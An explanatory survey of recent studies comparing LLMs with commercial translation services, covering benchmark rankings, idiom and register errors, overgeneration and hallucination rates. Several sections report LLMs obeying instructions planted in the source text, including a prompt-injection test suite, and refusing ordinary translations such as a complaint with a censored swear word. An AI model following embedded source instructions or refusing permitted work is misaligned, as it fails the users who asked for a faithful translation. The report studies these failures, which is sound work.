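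A commercial service's ranking can change a lot with the choice of test. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), Cohere's paper on its own translation model, scored 16 systems with an LLM judge on the WMT26 texts, and most of them with xCOMET on WMT24++, an expanded version of the 2024 test. Google Translate came 14th with the LLM judge and third with xCOMET. Both the texts and the metric changed, so either could be responsible. Cohere is a vendor, and the paper discloses that its lead author also helps to organise WMT.

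Translating each sentence separately prevents an LLM from using the rest of the document, for example to keep terms consistent. Balashov and colleagues chose this method because many translators' tools work one segment at a time. They describe the results for their local models as a lower bound. WMT gives systems the whole document and lets annotators see it.

The 2026 WMT penalty for ignoring instructions, which can lower the score of an accurate translation, probably favoured LLMs too. Google Translate and DeepL did badly at following instructions in Cohere's tests. They scored 38.1 and 47.8 when given a list of required terms, while most of the LLMs scored above 75.

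In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's paper on its own translation models, the gap in scores grows with the difficulty of the task. FLORES-200 is an older benchmark of short, mostly self-contained sentences. The first two columns cover translation to and from English, in 31 better-supported languages and 64 lower-resource ones. Two LLM judges gave the scores, and all the LLMs in the table used reasoning.

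| System | FLORES-200, better-supported languages | FLORES-200, lower-resource languages | WMT26 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 | 87.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 66.5 |
| iFlytek Translator | 87.1 | 76.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (a small LLM) | 87.8 | 64.1 | 60.7 |

Microsoft Translator scores 6 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on ordinary sentences, 14 lower in the lower-resource languages and 23 lower on the WMT26 texts. With a different LLM as judge, the gaps shrink to 4, 10 and 15 points, but they are still smallest on ordinary sentences and largest on the WMT26 texts.

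These figures are worth following up, but they are not reliable enough to rank the systems, because they come from a vendor and LLM judges can favour output like their own. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored highest on the WMT26 texts, was also one of the two judges.

LLMs vary widely in quality. In the last row of the table, Microsoft Translator beat Gemma 4 E2B, a model small enough for modest hardware, on all three tests. WMT's winners are among the largest models available, and findings about them don't carry over to a free model on a laptop.

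Balashov and colleagues chose their prompt by having eight local models translate 118 English sentences into German with each of 11 candidates. The winning prompt described the readers as academics or experts, although a guide to living with paralysis is presumably for patients and their families. If GPT-5.2 received the same prompt, that instruction may have made its wording less like the published translations that COMET used for comparison. Any of the systems may also have seen those translations in training, because they are public. WMT avoids this problem by commissioning new translations.

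The best service for one language can be mediocre for another, as DeepL's Chinese result shows. Local specialists can also do well where global services don't. Tencent's judges gave iFlytek Translator 76.8 and Microsoft Translator 55.8 for translation between Mandarin and five languages or varieties of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than both, at 92.1.

Balashov and colleagues classify DeepL, which beat GPT-5.2, as an NMT system, citing DeepL's website. But DeepL's LLM had covered all its languages since April 2025, so the system they tested may well have been an LLM trained specially for translation. In Cohere's test, the LLM judge gave DeepL NextGen, apparently DeepL's LLM, 81.4 on the WMT26 texts, close to the general LLMs Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5 (both 81.6) and far above Google Translate (68.2).

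The widest gaps in these studies may therefore be between LLMs and older NMT models, regardless of which company sells them. None of the studies had people compare a system identified as DeepL's LLM or the Gemini version of Google Translate with the strongest general LLMs on the same documents.

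## Do language models make different errors from commercial systems?

Language models and commercial systems make partly different errors. The clearest difference is that an LLM sometimes does something other than translate, such as adding comments, declining the request, or following an instruction in the source text. Neural machine translation systems, which almost all commercial services used until 2024, rarely do any of this. They seem more likely to translate idioms word for word and to get the tone wrong, but there is less evidence for this, and weaker LLMs make the same errors.

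WMT's 2026 annotations have no error categories, so they can't show whether language models make different errors from commercial systems. The evidence comes from smaller studies, several of which tested only LLMs.

### The first comparisons by error type

Researchers first compared the types of errors in LLM and NMT translations in 2022 and 2023, using models that are now several generations old. Vilar and colleagues compared PaLM, then Google's main LLM, with Google Translate and found that PaLM translated less literally but left out more of the source. Hendy and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT models with NMT systems, partly by looking for words in the source or the translation that had no counterpart in the other. Raunak and colleagues studied literalness specifically and concluded that GPT translations from English were less literal than NMT translations.

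A word with no counterpart in the other language can be a sign of an error or of a good translation. When a translator turns *Der Beamte drückte ein Auge zu* into "The officer turned a blind eye", nothing in the German corresponds to "blind", but the translation is correct. If a system drops *am Abend* ("in the evening") from another sentence, those words also have no counterpart, but this is an omission. Counting unmatched words therefore mixes omissions with free translation, and can make a system that handles idioms well seem to omit content.

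### Idioms and other culture-bound expressions

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Worlds*, list literal translation as one of seven errors that systems make with idioms, slang and references to local customs. The table applies their categories to the Chinese proverb "a good horse doesn't turn back to eat grass", which means that someone who has moved on doesn't go back. The faulty translations are made up.

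| Error | What goes wrong | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The expression disappears | (nothing) |
| Literalization | The words survive but the meaning doesn't | "A good horse doesn't turn back for grass." |
| Sense error | The system picks the wrong meaning | "A good horse is never put out to grass." |
| Neutralization | The meaning survives but the cultural colour doesn't | "He won't go back." |
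| Mis-substitution | A misleading equivalent replaces the expression | "You can't teach an old dog new tricks." |
| Pragmatic shift | The politeness or social tone changes | "Only a loser would crawl back." |
| Over-interpretation | The translation adds explanation or judgement | "As the Chinese say, pride matters more than comfort." |

Han and colleagues collected 7,959 Chinese passages with English translations and tested three open translation models and six LLMs, the strongest of which was GPT-5.1. The stronger LLMs conveyed the intended meaning somewhat more often than the translation models, but every kind of system failed often. The mix of errors varied by system. None of the three translation models is a commercial service, so the results are only indirect evidence about Google Translate or DeepL.

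The study also gives reason to distrust comparisons that rely on automatic metrics. All four metrics that Han and colleagues examined, including COMET, were sensitive to omissions, but none was sensitive to literal translations or over-interpretation. If LLMs omit more and NMT systems translate more literally, as the early studies suggested, such metrics will penalise LLMs for their typical error but not NMT systems for theirs.

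*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial services. Volunteers wrote 3,456 examples in 109 languages, most of them short texts. For each example, a website showed translations from up to ten systems to the volunteer and accepted the example only if all but two failed. The volunteer also wrote rules for a correct translation, such as "the word for 'nurse' must not imply a woman", and an LLM checked translations against them. Another volunteer who knew both languages reviewed each example.

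The most common difficulties were metaphors (1,082 examples), cultural references (986) and words with several meanings (946), so the benchmark largely tests whether a system can avoid translating too literally. The table shows results for some of the 29 systems on 911 of the texts, with Google's open model Gemma 4 as the checker.

| System | Did volunteers see its output? | Texts that passed every rule |
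|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | No | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 3.4% |
| Google Translate | Yes | 2.9% |
| Lara (a translation service) | No | 2.3% |
| NLLB (an open NMT model) | No | 2.1% |

These figures don't measure performance on ordinary texts, because volunteers kept only examples that most systems mistranslated. This selection also puts the systems whose translations volunteers saw at a disadvantage. But that doesn't explain the gap between services and strong LLMs, since Lara, a service whose translations volunteers never saw, did no better than Google Translate. In a smaller test, people scored translations of 317 examples without seeing the rules. Google Translate averaged 39 out of 100, GPT-5.4 Mini 53, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77 and the volunteers' own translations 81.

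Claude Haiku 4.5, a small LLM, failed about as often as the translation services, so LLMs can't all be treated as one group. Individual examples also show differences among LLMs. One Greek text ends with an idiom that literally tells a man named Charalambos to go and cry, and means that everything has gone wrong. Google Translate produced "Claf' the Charalambe", which is mostly Greek in English letters. Cohere's Command A conveyed the meaning but kept the name, writing "It's all over, Charalampos." Gemma 4 wrote "Cry me a river", an English idiom that mocks the person complaining. Han and colleagues call this kind of error a mis-substitution, and it may mislead readers more than Google's error because it looks like a finished translation.

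LLMs also translate slang literally. In one French example, a teenager says that Aloïs is no longer *mon pain* ("my crush"), which Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V4 Pro both translated as "my bread".

Unlike plain NMT systems, LLMs can use notes about a text's difficulties. When Zouhar and colleagues gave LLMs the volunteers' rules together with the text, the average pass rate rose from 7.3 to 89.8 per cent. This isn't a fair test of translation, because many rules practically contain the answer. When the LLMs had to write their own rules first, the rate was only 13.0 per cent. Still, a client who knows where the difficulties are can prevent many literal errors by giving an LLM such notes in advance.

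### Context and register

Some literal translations are wrong only in context. Zouhar and colleagues reproduce a passage from WMT's 2026 test in which someone says that "he" was "travelling beautifully". The passage doesn't mention a horse, but the human Czech translation uses "galloped", so the subject is presumably a racehorse. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that he "ran" beautifully, while Google Translate used the Czech verb for going on a journey. Human annotators gave Google Translate 70 points out of 100, Gemini 90 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100. An automatic metric gave Google Translate 86, higher than its scores for either LLM or the human translation.

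Errors from lost context between sentences probably depend at least as much on how much text a system receives as on the kind of model. NMT systems are at a disadvantage because they learn mainly from separate sentence pairs, but an LLM loses much of its advantage when it receives one sentence at a time, as GPT-5.2 did in the medical sentences study. Even an LLM that receives the whole document may fail to use it.

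*A Two-Track Evaluation of LLM and NMT Translation for Regulated Pension Communication* (Radunovic, 2026) compared GPT-4 with Azure Translator, Microsoft's commercial service, on six excerpts from Dutch pension texts. Native speakers of seven languages rated the translations for meaning, readability and register (the level of formality and the tone that suit a reader) without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred GPT-4 in all seven languages, and its lead was largest in register.

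This is direct evidence from human evaluation that an LLM and a commercial service differ in one kind of error, but the study is small, uses specialist text and tests GPT-4, an old model. Radunovic also compared three commercial NMT services and six LLMs on a single five-paragraph document, using automatic metrics. The best systems scored similarly, and their order changed with the language. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) reports that wrong terms make up almost half of DeepL's errors, so a different error can dominate in specialist texts.

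### Comments, labels and alternative translations

Overgeneration is the most visible error that LLMs have brought to translation. *TransClean* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) measured how often it happens by having 12 open-weight LLMs translate 66,000 sentences in 22 language pairs, with up to three prompts. The first prompt contained only the source language's label followed by the text, and the target language's label followed by a blank. The second asked for a translation, and the third also told the model to output only the target text.

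A simple program then flagged outputs with explanations or text in the wrong language. The table shows the share it flagged for half of the models.

| Model | Labels only | Request to translate | Request for the translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.3% | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | Not tested | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.6% | 28.1% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6% | 69.5% | 7.1% |
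| Tower-Plus 72B | 5.2% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The same model can therefore add text to nearly every translation or to very few, depending on one clause in the prompt. When a study reports a high overgeneration rate for an LLM, the prompt may be mostly responsible. The labels-only prompt is close to the format that Google Cloud recommends for translating with Gemini, but Qian and Scherrer didn't test Gemini, which could behave quite differently from Gemma with that format.

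Even with the strictest prompt, the program flagged about 3 per cent of outputs. Some of these are probably false alarms, because the program looks for English words such as "explanation", which can also appear in a correct English translation. This may be why nine of the 12 models scored between 3.2 and 4.2 per cent with that prompt, although they differ greatly in size and quality.

Qian and Scherrer used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the extra text from the first prompt into 12 patterns, and checked the patterns and examples by hand. Explanations made up about 33 per cent, alternative translations 15 per cent, and off-topic replies 12 per cent, including one in which the model introduced itself as a helpful AI assistant. Preambles such as "Here is the translation" made up 9 per cent. Output that repeated the source beside the translation, output in the wrong language, and language labels each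 made up about 7 per cent. These shares are rough estimates, though a second LLM ranked the patterns in a similar order.

*FilBench* (2025), a test of LLMs in Filipino, includes a hand count of 100 failed outputs from GPT-4o in tasks such as translation. Of these, 47 were far longer than needed, 34 didn't follow the instructions and 19 contained hallucinations. The count covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o, an older model, fails.

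A company that builds a product on an LLM can try to strip out the extra text. Qian and Scherrer found it easier to detect this text than to recover the translation. Their best method, which used the LLM Qwen3.5, correctly classified more than 96 per cent of outputs as clean (free of extra text) or not. It recovered exactly the right translation in 54 per cent of artificial examples and 52 per cent of real ones, though any difference in wording counted as a failure, even if the meaning was right. Another LLM, Aya, reworded about 40 per cent of the translations that were already clean, so cleaning can change a good translation.

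### Inventions and useful clarifications

An explanation after the translation is a nuisance, but a reader can recognise it. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, were more concerned with additions inside the translation. They work at Language Weaver, a machine translation provider, and their automatic quality checker had been rating some LLM translations as good when professional translators had not. Many of these translations contained a few words that weren't in the source.

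They sort overgeneration by how far it departs from the source. They keep the oscillatory and detached types from NMT research, count refusals as detached, and separate two milder types:

- Partially detached output contains a translation together with extra material, such as "Certainly! Here is the translation".
- Minimally detached output is a largely correct translation with a small, plausible addition.

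The minimally detached group contains the risky cases, which Vasileva and Sim call confabulations. An English sentence called "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" a threat to peace, and the Dutch translation named the country as North Korea. In a description of a holiday home, "a view of the sea" became "a breathtaking view of the sea" in Italian. A large colour screen became "large and bright". Each addition suits its context, so a reader wouldn't question it.

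Hallucinations from NMT systems tend to look different from those of LLMs. Vasileva and Sim also used the NMT outputs that Guerreiro and colleagues had professional translators label in 2022. In these outputs, "The staff were very friendly and helpful" appears as a translation 104 times. Vasileva and Sim suspected that the data was artificial, but it came from a real NMT system. The system produced the same hotel sentence for unrelated sources, whereas the LLMs wrote additions to fit each text.

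Not every addition is an error. One LLM expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" for Italian readers and translated "A&E", the British term for a hospital emergency department, as *pronto soccorso*, the ordinary Italian term. Vasileva and Sim count these as explicitation, where a translator spells out what the original readers would have known. They also approve of an Italian version of "Al's was around the corner" that says "Al's shop", but this example is more doubtful because Al's could equally be a bar, and the LLM may have guessed.

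Vasileva and Sim tried two ways of detecting overgeneration. They retrained their quality checker on artificial examples, and they used CheckAlign, which links words in the translation to words in the source and flags any two or more consecutive translated words without a link. They report results by test set, not by kind of overgeneration, but some sets consist mainly of one kind.

| Test set | Cases of overgeneration | Found by quality checker | Found by CheckAlign | CheckAlign flags that were correct |
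|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM outputs from WMT's 2024 test, mainly refusals and comments | 54 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| Artificial examples with a preamble | 695 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed examples from development work | 239 | 54% | 34% | 20% |
| Small additions inside a translation | 22 | 18% | 77% | 22% |

CheckAlign easily found refusals, comments and preambles, although the artificial examples couldn't test for false alarms because all of them had a preamble. Small additions were much harder to detect. CheckAlign found 17 of the 22, and the five it missed were each one word long, but it also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had not marked. Only three of those 59 were clear explicitations. Many of the others came from ordinary differences between languages, such as Italian using three words for English "get".

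Comparing words therefore can't yet distinguish inventions from clarifications, or either from normal phrasing. There were only 22 cases, all from LLMs of 2023. Unmatched words were hard to interpret in the early studies for the same reason. LLMs translate freely, which makes their output natural but also hides what they have added.

### Refusing to translate, and answering the source

Most of the overgeneration Vasileva and Sim found in the WMT outputs consisted of refusals and explanations. The stated reasons for refusing were vulgar language, threats and copyright. In one case the source text was a complaint about a file that wouldn't open, and it included a partly censored swear word. The model's response was an apology, a statement that it didn't feel comfortable translating the phrase, and an offer to translate a politer version. Translators of court transcripts or online abuse would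 often meet such texts. NMT systems aren't trained to decline requests, though a company can still put a filter in front of one.

The 54 cases can't be used to estimate how often LLMs refuse, because Vasileva and Sim looked for them among the lowest-scoring translations. Refusals were also uncommon in the Last Translation Benchmark, even though its texts are unusually hard. According to an LLM's labels, 44 of the 3,456 examples had at least one refusal among their translations, 48 had an incomplete output and 223 had an irrelevant one. The labels don't show which systems produced these outputs. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a language spoken in Tanzania, and recommended consulting linguistic experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the same question into Arabic as "Who are you?"

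Refusing to translate seems preferable when a system doesn't know a language, because the user at least knows there is a problem. Machine Translate's listing of the WMT 2026 programme includes Vasileva's challenge set on refusals, overgeneration and hallucination, titled *"I'm Sorry, I Can't Translate That"*.

A model trained only on translations should also hardly ever answer a question instead of translating it. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, gave the systems in WMT's 2024 competition plain questions to translate. GPT-4o mini, used as the judge, classified 6 per cent of the general LLMs' outputs and 7 per cent of the online services' outputs as answers instead of translations.

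This result is weak evidence that the two kinds of system behave alike. A second check showed that practically all of the online services' outputs still ended in a question mark, so the judge was probably wrong about most of that 7 per cent. Among general LLMs, 98 per cent of outputs ended in a question mark, so these models probably answered the questions in no more than about 2 per cent of cases. When the source text contained instructions that conflicted with the translation request, the online services and the LLMs tuned for translation were less affected than the general LLMs.

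The models in that test are two years old, but current LLMs can still mistake the source text for instructions. One example in the Last Translation Benchmark asks for a French translation of a short English text. The text begins with a bracketed note that the target language should be Japanese. Most of the LLMs followed the note and translated the rest into Japanese, while Google Translate translated both the note and the sentence into French. Only three examples in the benchmark are labelled with this error, and volunteers wrote the examples to make systems fail, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. However, this error is one of the few kinds of example on which a commercial service beat most of the LLMs.

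### Untranslated text and the wrong language

Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, write that before LLMs it was less common for systems to produce output in the wrong language, copy the source or produce something other than a translation. In their own data, dedicated translation systems copy the source too. They ran English Reddit posts, with the misspellings and slang left in, through the systems in WMT's 2025 competition. One post complains that politics used to be "moooorrreeee poollliitte" and calls for a return to "The Discouuurrrse".

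Given an English sentence with four stretched words, such as "poollliitte", ONLINE-W, one of WMT's anonymous commercial services, returned the whole sentence in English. NLLB left three of the four stretched words in English. GPT-4.1 translated everything and stretched the Czech words to match. Several other LLMs produced normal-looking Czech with the wrong meaning. For example, Tower-Plus 72B and Gemma 3 12B both misread "poollliitte" and wrote that politics used to be more *political*. A Czech reader will immediately notice leftover English but has no reason to suspect that "political" is a mistranslation.

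The reference-free metric CometKiwi gave NLLB's half-English translation the highest score. Bawden and Sagot stress that a single example can't support general conclusions. In this case, general LLMs tended to translate more of the sentence, while dedicated systems tended either to standardise it or to leave parts of it untranslated.

Wrong-language rates for LLMs depend on the prompt, as overgeneration does. With the two looser prompts in TransClean, the program flagged 31.8 per cent of Gemma 3's outputs as being in the wrong language. That share equals seven of the 22 language pairs, so the program most likely flagged every output in seven pairs because Gemma's long English explanations outweighed the translations. With the strictest prompt, the rate fell to 0.5 per cent. It was also below 1 per cent for most of the other models, but it was 4.0 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B and 14.2 per cent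 for a less common type of LLM with a separate encoder.

Qian and Scherrer found that output in the wrong language was mostly in English or the source language. Output in the source language is the same error as a sentence that an NMT system leaves untranslated. Fluent translation into a third language, such as Chinese instead of the requested Japanese, is distinctive of LLMs.

### When commercial services adopt LLMs

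A commercial service that switches to an LLM can take on the LLM's errors. In February 2026, for example, users got Google Translate's Gemini-based mode to describe itself instead of translating. Companies can reduce such errors with better prompts and filters.

LLMs can also become more like NMT systems. Tower-Plus 72B, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further for translation, produced flagged output 5 per cent of the time when the prompt only labelled the languages, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B. The two models also differ in size, but the specialised training more plausibly explains most of the gap. Qwen3, which is not a translation model, had a similarly low rate, so newer general LLMs may also be producing less flagged output.

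None of these studies compared a service's error types before and after it adopted an LLM, so they don't show how far the error profiles of commercial systems and LLMs have converged. The Last Translation Benchmark doesn't identify which version of Google Translate it tested. The service translated idioms literally and was unaffected by the note about Japanese, as one would expect from NMT. Testing the Gemini-based mode on the same examples would show whether it still translates idioms literally and whether it follows instructions in the source text, as LLMs tend to do.

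## How often do language models hallucinate when they translate?

A strong LLM translating ordinary text into a widely spoken language probably hallucinates in about one in 3,000 outputs, possibly more. This estimate comes from models released in 2024 and 2025 and uses a wide definition of hallucination that includes translations in the wrong language. There is no comparable estimate for low-resource languages, where a model can fail on every sentence. In a 2026 test, researchers asked GPT-5.4 to translate into Kurmanji, the northern variety of Kurdish, and it wrote every sentence in Sorani, a different variety.

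Published hallucination rates run from zero to 84 per cent, mostly because researchers calculate them over different sets of translations. Suppose a model translates 100,000 sentences and hallucinates in 30 of them. Ten of the 30 are among 500 social media posts written in capital letters. A quality checker flags 200 translations as bad, including all 30 hallucinations. The hallucination rate is 0.03 per cent of all sentences, 2 per cent of the posts and 15 per cent of the flagged translations. All three rates are correct, but only the first is an estimate of the rate to expect in another 100,000 such sentences.

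The choice of sentences also matters with real models. According to Slator's *How Apple Wants to Fix Hallucinations in AI Translation*, researchers at Apple linked hallucinations to quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals in the source text. Their paper, *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, reports that further training cut the hallucination rate by 96 per cent on average across five language pairs. That would reduce a rate of one in 100 to one in 2,500, or one in 3,000 to one in 75,000, so the percentage means little without the starting rate.

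### ChatGPT and NMT models in 2023

Most early studies of hallucination used small NMT systems trained on a single language pair. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested much larger models in more than 100 translation directions. They used three sizes of M2M-100, Meta's open NMT model for 100 languages; SMaLL100, a small NMT model distilled from the largest M2M-100; and one LLM, ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5. The final version of the study added GPT-4. These models are long out of date, but the results show how much the hallucination rate can vary by language.

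In the main test, the NMT models translated about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences in each direction between English and each of 32 other languages. Two detectors then checked the translations for hallucinations. ALTI+ measures how much the source contributed to the model's choice of words, and flags translations that barely depend on the source. The other detects repetition by flagging any translation whose most frequent four-word sequence occurs at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source.

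Guerreiro and colleagues set the ALTI+ cut-off at the lowest 0.02 per cent of scores for well-supported languages, because earlier work had found hallucinations at about that rate. The rates for high-resource languages therefore depend partly on this choice. The gaps between groups of languages are more informative, since the cut-off stayed the same.

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource (16 directions) | Mid-resource (38) | High-resource (10) |
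|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M small | 0.4 billion | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0.000% |
| SMaLL100 | 0.3 billion | 2.35% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

The largest M2M model had an average hallucination rate of 2.8 per cent across all 64 translation directions, with zero in the high-resource directions and 11.2 per cent in the low-resource ones. The median for the low-resource directions was 2.2 per cent, so a few directions with very high rates raised the average.

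The smallest M2M hallucinated more often when translating out of English (6.2 per cent of translations) than into it (1.8 per cent). Among 25 language pairs that didn't include English, the medium M2M hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian into Armenian and from Afrikaans into Zulu. Overall, the models hallucinated no more often on medical texts about COVID-19 than on Wikipedia. Their hallucinations in low-resource languages were mostly text unrelated to the source, while those in other languages were mostly repetition. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language.

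ChatGPT and GPT-4 are missing from these results because ALTI+ needs access to a model's internal calculations, which OpenAI doesn't provide. The study therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT hallucinated on ordinary text. It compared ChatGPT with the NMT models in a different test, which used damaged sentences.

For each of 31 languages, Guerreiro and colleagues took the English sentences that every model translated tolerably and kept the 20% with the best translations. They misspelled words, changed the capitalisation or put a common word at the front, and had the models translate the sentences again. If the new translation had almost nothing in common with a human one, they counted it as a hallucination.

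| Target languages | ChatGPT | M2M small | M2M large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource (7) | 0.059% | 0.261% | 0.296% |
| Mid-resource (19) | 0.183% | 0.140% | 0.017% |
| High-resource (5) | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0.000% |

ChatGPT had the lowest hallucination rate of any model in low-resource languages and the highest in mid-resource ones, but the counts behind these rates are small. The figures are consistent with about 1,200 damaged sentences per language. On that basis, ChatGPT's 0.183 per cent is about 42 hallucinations across 19 languages, and its 0.059 per cent is about five across seven languages.

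The largest M2M model hallucinated in 0.3 per cent of damaged low-resource sentences but 11.2 per cent of ordinary ones. The rate for damaged sentences is lower because that test left out every sentence that any of the models had translated badly before it was damaged, which removed the sentences on which low-resource models usually fail. The test measures how easily damaging a sentence spoils a good translation.

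ChatGPT's hallucinations also differed from those of the NMT models. It translated into the wrong language, added text or stated that the task was impossible. In one case it replied that it couldn't translate a sentence into Vietnamese because the sentence was in English. It never produced the endless repetition common in the NMT models, and nearly all its hallucinations disappeared when the researchers asked again. People checked more than 200 translations from this test and found that over 85 per cent of the detected hallucinations contained material detached from the source.

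The researchers also gave ChatGPT, GPT-4 and NLLB, another open NMT model, the sentences on which M2M models had hallucinated. These systems translated them better and with almost no repetition, whereas other M2M models often failed on the same sentences. Models from different families tend to fail on different sentences, which complicates any test built from one model's failures.

### How Wu and colleagues collected 5,435 hallucinations

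By 2025, the existing hallucination tests were of this kind, because researchers had built most of them from the failures of NMT systems. Wu and colleagues, from Tianjin University and Alibaba, found that leading LLMs hallucinated on none of the sentences in them. They therefore built a new test, HalloMTBench, from the failures of LLMs, in four steps:

1. For each of 11 target languages, they drew 370,000 English texts at random, 150,000 from WMT's 2024 materials and 220,000 from HPLT, a collection of web text. The languages were Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. The total was 4.07 million texts.
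2. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max each translated all of them at a temperature of 0, which gave about 16 million outputs.
3. Three other LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) judged every output. An output became a candidate if at least two of them found a hallucination.
4. Five professional linguists checked the candidates and sorted them into the four types of Wu and colleagues' taxonomy: untranslated content, incorrect language, extraneous addition and repetition. Lead annotators reviewed a tenth of each linguist's daily work.

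The result was 5,435 confirmed hallucinations. Dividing by the number of outputs gives the overall rate:

5,435 ÷ (4 × 4,070,000) = 0.033 per cent, or about one in 3,000

This is the best available estimate of how often LLMs hallucinate on ordinary text, because the researchers chose the texts at random and counted failures across all the outputs. It is probably too low.

The linguists saw only what at least two LLM judges had flagged, so they never saw hallucinations that fewer judges noticed. If the judges caught half of the hallucinations, the true rate would be about one in 1,500. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists in 94 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the type of hallucination. But they measured this on the 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, all of which the judges had already flagged once, so high agreement was almost certain and can't show how many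 hallucinations the judges missed.

It is also unclear how many candidates the linguists rejected, and whether these included real hallucinations that were borderline or hard to classify. The taxonomy leaves out omissions, ordinary mistranslations and minor additions. According to the main description, the four models translated all 4.07 million texts, but an appendix mentions only the WMT texts at this step. If the models translated only those, the rate would be about one in 1,200.

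An example from Wu and colleagues suggests the count may be too high. They report that a heading about small arms came out in Chinese instead of Japanese, but its term for small arms, 小型武器, is also the usual Japanese term, and the two languages write the dates in the heading the same way. A Japanese reader would probably accept the translation. If other short texts had the same problem, the benchmark includes some correct translations counted as errors. The true rate is therefore probably at least one in 3,000, but this isn't certain.

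*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection, for which professional translators marked hallucinated passages in 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs. It is meant for developing programs that detect hallucinations. These programs need many examples to learn from, so hallucinations may be much more common in the data than in ordinary output.

### Why "60 per cent" is a misreading

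Wu and colleagues then had 17 LLMs translate the source texts of the 5,435 hallucinations and used the same three judges to count hallucinations in the new translations.

| Model | Hallucination rate on HalloMTBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.53% |
| GPT-4o | 33.61% |
| Seed-X-PPO-7B (a small translation model from ByteDance) | 83.99% |

In one passage they give the range as about 33 per cent to nearly 58 per cent, presumably leaving out Seed-X as an outlier. News reports presented this as a general finding about translation. For example, Voss (2026) is headlined *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* and states that LLMs hallucinate in translation at rates between 33 and nearly 60 per cent. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* put the results under the heading "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board".

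These rates apply only to texts on which an LLM had already hallucinated, about one in 750 of the texts the researchers started with. GPT-4o mini hallucinated on 33 per cent of these 5,435 texts, or about 1,800. It had translated all 4.07 million texts in the first step, so its overall rate was about 0.04 per cent, or one in about 2,250. Someone using it for ordinary translation should expect a rate much closer to 0.04 per cent than to 33 per cent. The benchmark isn't medical. Voss's headline mentions patients because the article combines the study with an unrelated incident at a hospital.

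HalloMTBench can also rank models wrongly by how often they hallucinate, because its texts came from the failures of four particular models. Suppose model X hallucinates on 4,070 of the 4.07 million texts, none of which caused trouble for any of the four. Its rate on HalloMTBench would be zero. If model Y hallucinates on only 2,035 texts, half as many, but the benchmark includes all of them, its rate would be 37 per cent. The benchmark measures how far a model shares the weaknesses of the four, which is related to how often it hallucinates but isn't the same.

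The four models are at a disadvantage because the benchmark contains only texts that at least one of them failed on. If they all repeated their original translations, their average rate would be at least 25 per cent. The other 13 models have no such minimum. GPT-4o mini was one of the four and had the lowest rate despite this disadvantage.

Another problem is that all three judges were also among the 17 models tested. Two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finished second and third. A model that tends to make a certain error may also overlook it when judging, although two judges must agree to decide a case.

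None of this accounts for Seed-X's rate of 84 per cent. Seed-X wasn't used to choose the texts, so the selection didn't guarantee any of its failures. Wu and colleagues also found that small open models hallucinated more than large commercial ones. But they gave every model the same general prompt, and models tuned for translation can depend on particular wording, so some of Seed-X's failures may be due to the prompt.

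### Which errors, languages and lengths

The types of hallucination differed between the models that produced the benchmark. Extraneous additions made up 68.8 per cent of Qwen3-Max's hallucinations, while output in the wrong language made up 66.8 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 69.2 per cent of GPT-4o mini's. Running a language identification program on every translation could catch most of the Gemini and GPT-4o mini cases. It would miss at least two-thirds of Qwen3-Max's, because the invented details are in the right language. These percentages are shares of each model's hallucinations, so they don't show which model invents content most often.

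The target language made an even bigger difference. Each language had 370,000 texts and four translations of each, so the counts convert directly into rates:

| English to | Hallucinations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 1,025 | One in 1,400 |
| Japanese | 784 | One in 1,900 |
| Vietnamese | 698 | One in 2,100 |
| Chinese | 51 | One in 29,000 |

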